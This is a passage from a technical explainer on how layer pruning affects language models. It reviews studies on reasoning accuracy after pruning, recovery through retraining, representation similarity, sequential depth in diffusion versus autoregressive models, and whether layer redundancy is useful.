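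The models also lost a lot of accuracy on GSM8K, a school maths test where they had to write out their solutions. In the worst cases, removing a single layer from Qwen3-8B cut accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Song and colleagues single out layers 6, 23 and 35, which span almost the whole stack. In Llama-3.1-8B, the worst losses came from early and middle layers, so the two models don't share one "reasoning region".

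Layer 35 is the last layer of Qwen3-8B, so it can't pass an intermediate result to a later layer. It can still matter to a long calculation because it affects which token the model generates, and that token becomes input to the next pass.

The task matters as well as the format, though their effects are hard to separate here. On HellaSwag, removing early layers from Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score by up to 30 points, while removing later ones barely changed it. On a task of looking up stored pairs, removing one of the first few layers lowered the score by up to 80 points, and later layers again mattered little. Song and colleagues scored both tasks by likelihood, as they did MathQA, a maths test. On MathQA, removing middle layers also lowered the score, but no drop exceeded about 8 points. This suggests that format explains a good part of the contrast with GSM8K, although a low starting score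 on MathQA would also limit how far the score could fall.

### What do pruned models lose?

*Layer pruning* permanently removes layers to make a model smaller and faster. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors that accumulate over a long reply could explain why pruning damages written reasoning. They gave models 200 problems such as $(7+5)-6$ and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing certain middle layers from Llama 3.1 8B still caused substantial drops in accuracy. Errors cannot accumulate before the first token, so the model had lost some of its ability to do arithmetic.

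Another explanation is that pruned models get stuck in loops. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B between 512 and 8,192 tokens to reason about hard maths and science questions. The full model improved with more tokens. With two or three layers removed, the model did much worse and barely improved with more tokens. In sample replies, a second pruned model repeated the same deduction or kept doubting a correct answer.

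Loops are probably only part of the problem. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing layer 24 from Mistral 7B made its text much more repetitive but did not lower its task scores to match, because the model kept generating text after giving a valid answer. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, text quality stayed largely intact near the layers whose removal most harmed maths and code. Some pruned models also failed to close brackets in their code, which suggests that this skill also depends on particular layers.

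A lower score can mean that a model can no longer solve a problem or that it succeeds less often. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (Song and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes these cases by sampling many replies to each problem. Its measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. A pruned model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 512 attempts.

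Two mixture-of-experts models had up to 2,048 attempts at each maths problem and 512 at each code problem. With half of their layers removed, they could solve only 9.4% and 5.4% of the problems they could originally solve. Removing half of the experts in each layer instead kept this share at about 100%, even though single-attempt accuracy fell. The comparison favours removing experts, because a model that loses experts still uses about as many parameters per token as before, while a model that loses layers uses far fewer.

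Lucky guesses can also raise pass@k. Answers on AIME, one of the benchmarks, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would have an 87% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 2,048 attempts. High coverage on AIME is therefore weak evidence that a model can still reason. Low coverage is more informative, though Song and Zheng note that a success they never observed could be rare rather than impossible.

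### How much does retraining recover?

If a pruned model regains an ability after retraining, the remaining layers can support that ability, whatever the removed layers did. Shrestha and colleagues tested this by removing about a quarter of the layers from three models. They then trained all the weights of each pruned model on solutions written by its original model, eight for every GSM8K training problem. The table shows percentage accuracy on the test problems.

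| Model | Layers removed | After pruning | After retraining | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 of 32 | 0.9 | 51.5 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 of 28 | 2.1 | 65.2 | 89.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 of 32 | not given | 11.3 | 46.1 |

Retraining took Llama from solving almost none of the problems to solving half of them, so its score just after pruning was a poor guide to what 24 layers can do. None of the three models returned to its original level, but even the retrained scores are only lower bounds. When the same researchers retrained a pruned Llama on answers to general instructions, updating only small adapters, it reached 60.1% on GSM8K. Training every weight on GSM8K itself gave only 51.5%, so that lower score must partly reflect the training method. Reinforcement learning also raised the score of a Mistral with seven layers removed to 28.5%.

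Minitron is a harder case. Its developers pruned Llama 3.1 8B to 16 layers and then trained it on about 94 billion tokens. The original model scored 58% on the one-token arithmetic test. The pruned version fell to 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing a digit at random, and did not recover after further training. The developers reported better results on other tasks after several more rounds of training. Shrestha and colleagues treat Minitron as suggestive evidence and don't claim recovery is impossible.

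After general retraining, the pruned Llama kept 90% of its original score on multiple-choice classification tests and 63% on tasks that required writing. Some of this gap arises because a model can get multiple-choice questions right by guessing. PIQA, for example, has two options per question and the original Llama scored about 80%, so a model that guessed every answer would keep 62% of the original score. Subtracting the guessing rate from both scores before computing the share would give a fairer comparison.

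Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 10,000 reasoning examples helped Qwen3-8B after two or three layers were removed, but the gap to the full model widened as both got more tokens to reason with. It is unknown whether a much longer training run would close the gap. The best comparison would be a 24-layer model trained from scratch on the original data, because it would show how much having fewer layers hurts performance without the damage from pruning.

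### Similar states, different decisions

Pruned models can fail even when many of their internal states still look much like those of the original. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed half the layers from Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B and Qwen3-4B, and accuracy on multiple-choice tests collapsed. They then matched each remaining layer with the most similar layer of the original model using CKA, which compares layers by their patterns of similarity between inputs.

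The layer of the original Llama3-8B that best matched the pruned model's last layer depended on which states were compared. It was layer 24 using states averaged over the tokens of each question, but layer 9 using only the state at the token where the model has to choose an option. The averages suggested that the pruned model still did most of the original's processing, but at the token where it had to choose, it had barely got beyond an early stage.

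An average over tokens can hide such a failure. Suppose a question has 100 tokens, and pruning completely changes the state of the last one but leaves the others unchanged. The average changes by only about a hundredth as much as that token's state, yet the model's answer comes from that token alone. A similarity measure should therefore include the positions where the model makes its predictions, which are the blanks in a diffusion model.

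Similar states at the right position don't guarantee accurate answers either. For Llama2-7B on HellaSwag, the pruned model's states at the choice position stayed similar to the original's even in deep layers, but its accuracy was no better than guessing. The original model was already poor at this task in the same set-up, so the pruned model closely resembled a model that couldn't choose well. CKA values can also be inflated here because Shi and colleagues used fewer questions (500) than Llama's states have channels (4,096). This affects both comparisons in Llama3-8B, so the contrast between layers 24 and 9 is more reliable than either similarity alone.

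They also used the logit lens to measure the score of the correct option minus that of the best wrong one. In the original Llama3-8B, this margin was negative until layer 18 and positive afterwards. Accuracy on a set of science questions was 72.3% with layer 17 removed, just before the change, and 82.7% with layer 19 removed, just after it. On these questions, the model therefore depended more on a layer where the margin was still negative than on one where it was already positive. On PIQA, removing either layer made almost no difference, so the result depends on the task.

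### Depth per pass is not total computation

A 32-layer diffusion model that takes 32 denoising steps applies $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ layers in sequence. A 32-layer autoregressive model applies the same number when it generates 32 tokens, because each new token needs another pass. For longer answers, the autoregressive model applies more layers in sequence than a diffusion model that still takes 32 steps. The table counts layer applications for a 256-token answer, excluding the prompt. The last column counts a layer once for every answer position it processes.

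| Method | Passes | Layers in sequence | Layer runs over all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, reusing earlier states | 256 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Diffusion, 32 steps | 32 | 1,024 | 262,144 |
| Diffusion, 256 steps | 256 | 8,192 | 2,097,152 |

With 32 steps, the diffusion model runs 32 times as many layers in total, but its longest possible chain of dependent layers is an eighth as long. Neither model necessarily uses its whole chain, and the links between passes are much narrower than the links between layers.

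Within a pass, each layer receives the full residual stream, which is 65,536 bits per token if it consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits. In the 32-step example, the diffusion model fills in eight tokens per step, so each step passes at most about 133 bits to the next, plus whatever the choice of positions conveys. The model normally discards everything else and recomputes its states from the text.

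An autoregressive model keeps the states of earlier tokens, but each layer can read only what the layer below it produced. Layer 20, for example, can read layer 19's output at earlier tokens, but not layer 32's. If the model computes a result in its last layers, it has to output that result as tokens before its early layers can use it.

Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, study what repeated passes add in principle by comparing masked diffusion models with *looped* transformers, which send the residual stream through the same layers repeatedly. The two can solve the same problems in the same number of rounds if the diffusion model has more blank positions to fill in. It needs them because it must store intermediate results as tokens instead of passing on the whole stream.

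A diffusion model's extra passes add new abilities only if the number of steps grows with the input length, $N$. With a fixed number of steps, the model can solve only the kinds of problem that an ordinary transformer can solve in one pass. With about $\log N$ steps, it can solve any problem that can be solved by reading the input once with a fixed amount of memory. If the number of steps grows as a power of $N$, it can do everything that a model writing step by step can do in a comparable number of tokens.

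To find the final order of five cups after 1,024 shuffles, a model can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, doing all the pairs at once. This leaves 512 rearrangements, then 256, and one after ten rounds. A diffusion model could in principle write each round's results in parallel. An autoregressive model that writes one result at a time needs a number of tokens proportional to the number of shuffles, assuming a widely accepted conjecture about parallel computation.

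Other problems gain much less from parallel work. To find the output of a logic circuit, for instance, a model may have to evaluate one gate before it can start on the next. Svete and Sabharwal expect autoregressive models to be more efficient on such problems because these models can reuse earlier states.

These proofs show what some transformer could compute, not what training produces. They also assume that the model chooses which blanks to fill. If a model fills blanks in random order and predicts every one perfectly, extra steps don't let it solve any new class of problems. It might have to fill in the final answer first, so it must already be able to solve the problem in one pass. Filling in the most confident predictions first, as LLaDA does, avoids this restriction.

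The theory doesn't distinguish a 16-layer model from a 32-layer one, because both depths are fixed, so it can't predict how removing six layers would affect performance. Extra passes can restore the total number of layer applications. LLaDA with 26 of its 32 layers needs 40 steps instead of 32 to reach at least 1,024 applications, and Qwen3-8B without three of its 36 layers needs 9% more tokens to match the full model. But Wang and colleagues gave pruned models far more than 9% extra tokens and saw no significant improvement. If a missing layer did part of a calculation that has to fit within one pass, repeating the remaining layers need not replace it.

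### Do models that use their layers better solve harder problems?

*DepthBench* comes closest to testing this. It trains ten kinds of transformer, each with about 400 million parameters, in shapes ranging from 16 wide layers to as many as 70 narrow ones. Most variants keep a single residual stream. *Hyper-connections* (HC) use four streams and learn how to mix them, while *attention residuals* (AttnRes) let each layer draw selectively on the outputs of all earlier layers.

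The table compares three designs. The first two columns give prediction loss on unseen text, where lower is better. The third column covers pairs of layers in the last three-quarters of a 32-layer model, and gives the share of pairs in which skipping the earlier layer changed the later layer's update by more than 45%.

| Design | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers | Strongly dependent pairs |
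|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 | about 1% |
| HC | 2.729 | 2.699 | about 7% |
| Full AttnRes | 2.751 | 2.718 | about 16% |

When the researchers made the models deeper and narrower, the standard model got slightly worse, while HC and AttnRes improved and kept improving up to 70 layers. Swapping two layers also did more harm in HC and AttnRes, so their layers were less interchangeable. This is good evidence that the design of the residual stream affects whether extra layers help. The gains are modest, however. HC's perplexity fell by about 3%, and its advantage from depth was not clear at 1.6 billion parameters.

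Better layer use also didn't always come with better prediction. A version of AttnRes that uses fewer computing resources by grouping layers into blocks reached a loss of 2.715 with 20 layers, but its loss rose with more layers. Its 20-layer loss was slightly lower than the full version's loss with 32 layers, even though the full version benefited more from depth.

Removing one layer at a time also doesn't identify the better design. On a set of easy science questions, HC and the standard model had similar profiles: both depended heavily on the first layer, and removing any one of most later layers did little harm. By that measure, HC's layers look just as redundant as the standard model's, despite HC's stronger links between layers and its gains from depth.

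None of this shows that HC or AttnRes can carry out longer calculations. *DepthBench* tested the models on code, science and maths, and found that deeper versions of both generally predicted the text better. But these tests gave the models the correct preceding tokens at every position and measured the probability they assigned to the correct next token. A model can do well at this by predicting the wording of a solution, and it never has to continue from its own mistakes. *DepthBench* includes no task designed to require a known number of sequential steps.

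Researchers could use the cup problem to fill this gap by training each design to give the final order in a single pass, then increasing the number of shuffles until it failed. If HC and AttnRes handled more shuffles than a standard model with the same number of layers and similar loss, that would link better layer use to more sequential computation. In tests on existing models, Csordás and colleagues found no link between a problem's difficulty and the depth used.

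### Redundancy may be useful

A layer may be useful even if removing it does the model little harm. Lad and colleagues suggest that residual connections let training build many shallow sub-networks that work in parallel, so the model doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. For example, suppose that ten layers each add 0.3 to the correct word's lead, with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.6. One layer alone would choose the wrong word 31% of the time, while all ten together would do so 5.7% of the time. Removing one of the ten raises the error rate only to 6.7%, so each layer looks almost redundant even though all of them contribute.

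Developers sometimes encourage this tolerance by dropping random layers during training, a method called *stochastic depth*. Belrose and colleagues point out that the residual image classifiers that tolerated deleted layers were not trained this way. The self-repair that McGrath and colleagues observed also arose without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Because their training did not require these models to cope with missing parts, the tolerance may be a by-product of the architecture rather than something the models learned because it was useful.

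Some apparent compensation doesn't involve a backup, such as the rescaling by the final normalisation that Rushing and Nanda measured. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that researchers studying self-repair have mostly deleted something and then looked for components that compensate. A component found this way could look like a backup when it only opposes the leading answer less than before.

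Shi and colleagues found some direct evidence of robustness by adding random noise to the states at different layers. Small amounts badly disrupted the model's choice when added before the correct option took the lead, but later layers tolerated much more. This tolerance would be useful if, for example, a developer stored the weights less precisely. To show that redundancy helps an unaltered model, however, researchers would have to compare models of equal size and training that differ in redundancy, and find that the more redundant ones make fewer mistakes on new inputs.

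### What each claim needs

Claims about layers range from what a probe can read to what a different training run could achieve, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A property is decodable at this layer | A probe that predicts it in new text and beats suitable controls | A high score that word identity alone could produce |
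| The layer is redundant on this task | Little loss when it is removed, with the format and generation method people will use | High similarity between the states before and after it |
| The model does not use the layer | Little effect on outputs and later layers across many tasks, with checks for self-repair and joint removal | One benchmark with one layer removed |
| The model is less capable | Worse results than a comparable model on tasks that need the ability, at equal total computation | An effective depth near the middle of the stack |
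| Better training would improve it | A training change that increases both layer use and performance, compared with a control that has the same budget | Weak late layers in a finished model |

LLaDA tolerates skipping its early layers on GSM8K, so those layers meet the standard for redundancy on that task, but only for one way of generating text. This doesn't show that the model leaves them unused, since its code scores fell more. The grown models that Kapl and colleagues trained relied more on their late layers than the ordinary model did, but predicted unseen text only about as well. Their greater use of depth would count as an improvement only if they also solved problems that the ordinary model could not, or solved the same problems more reliably.
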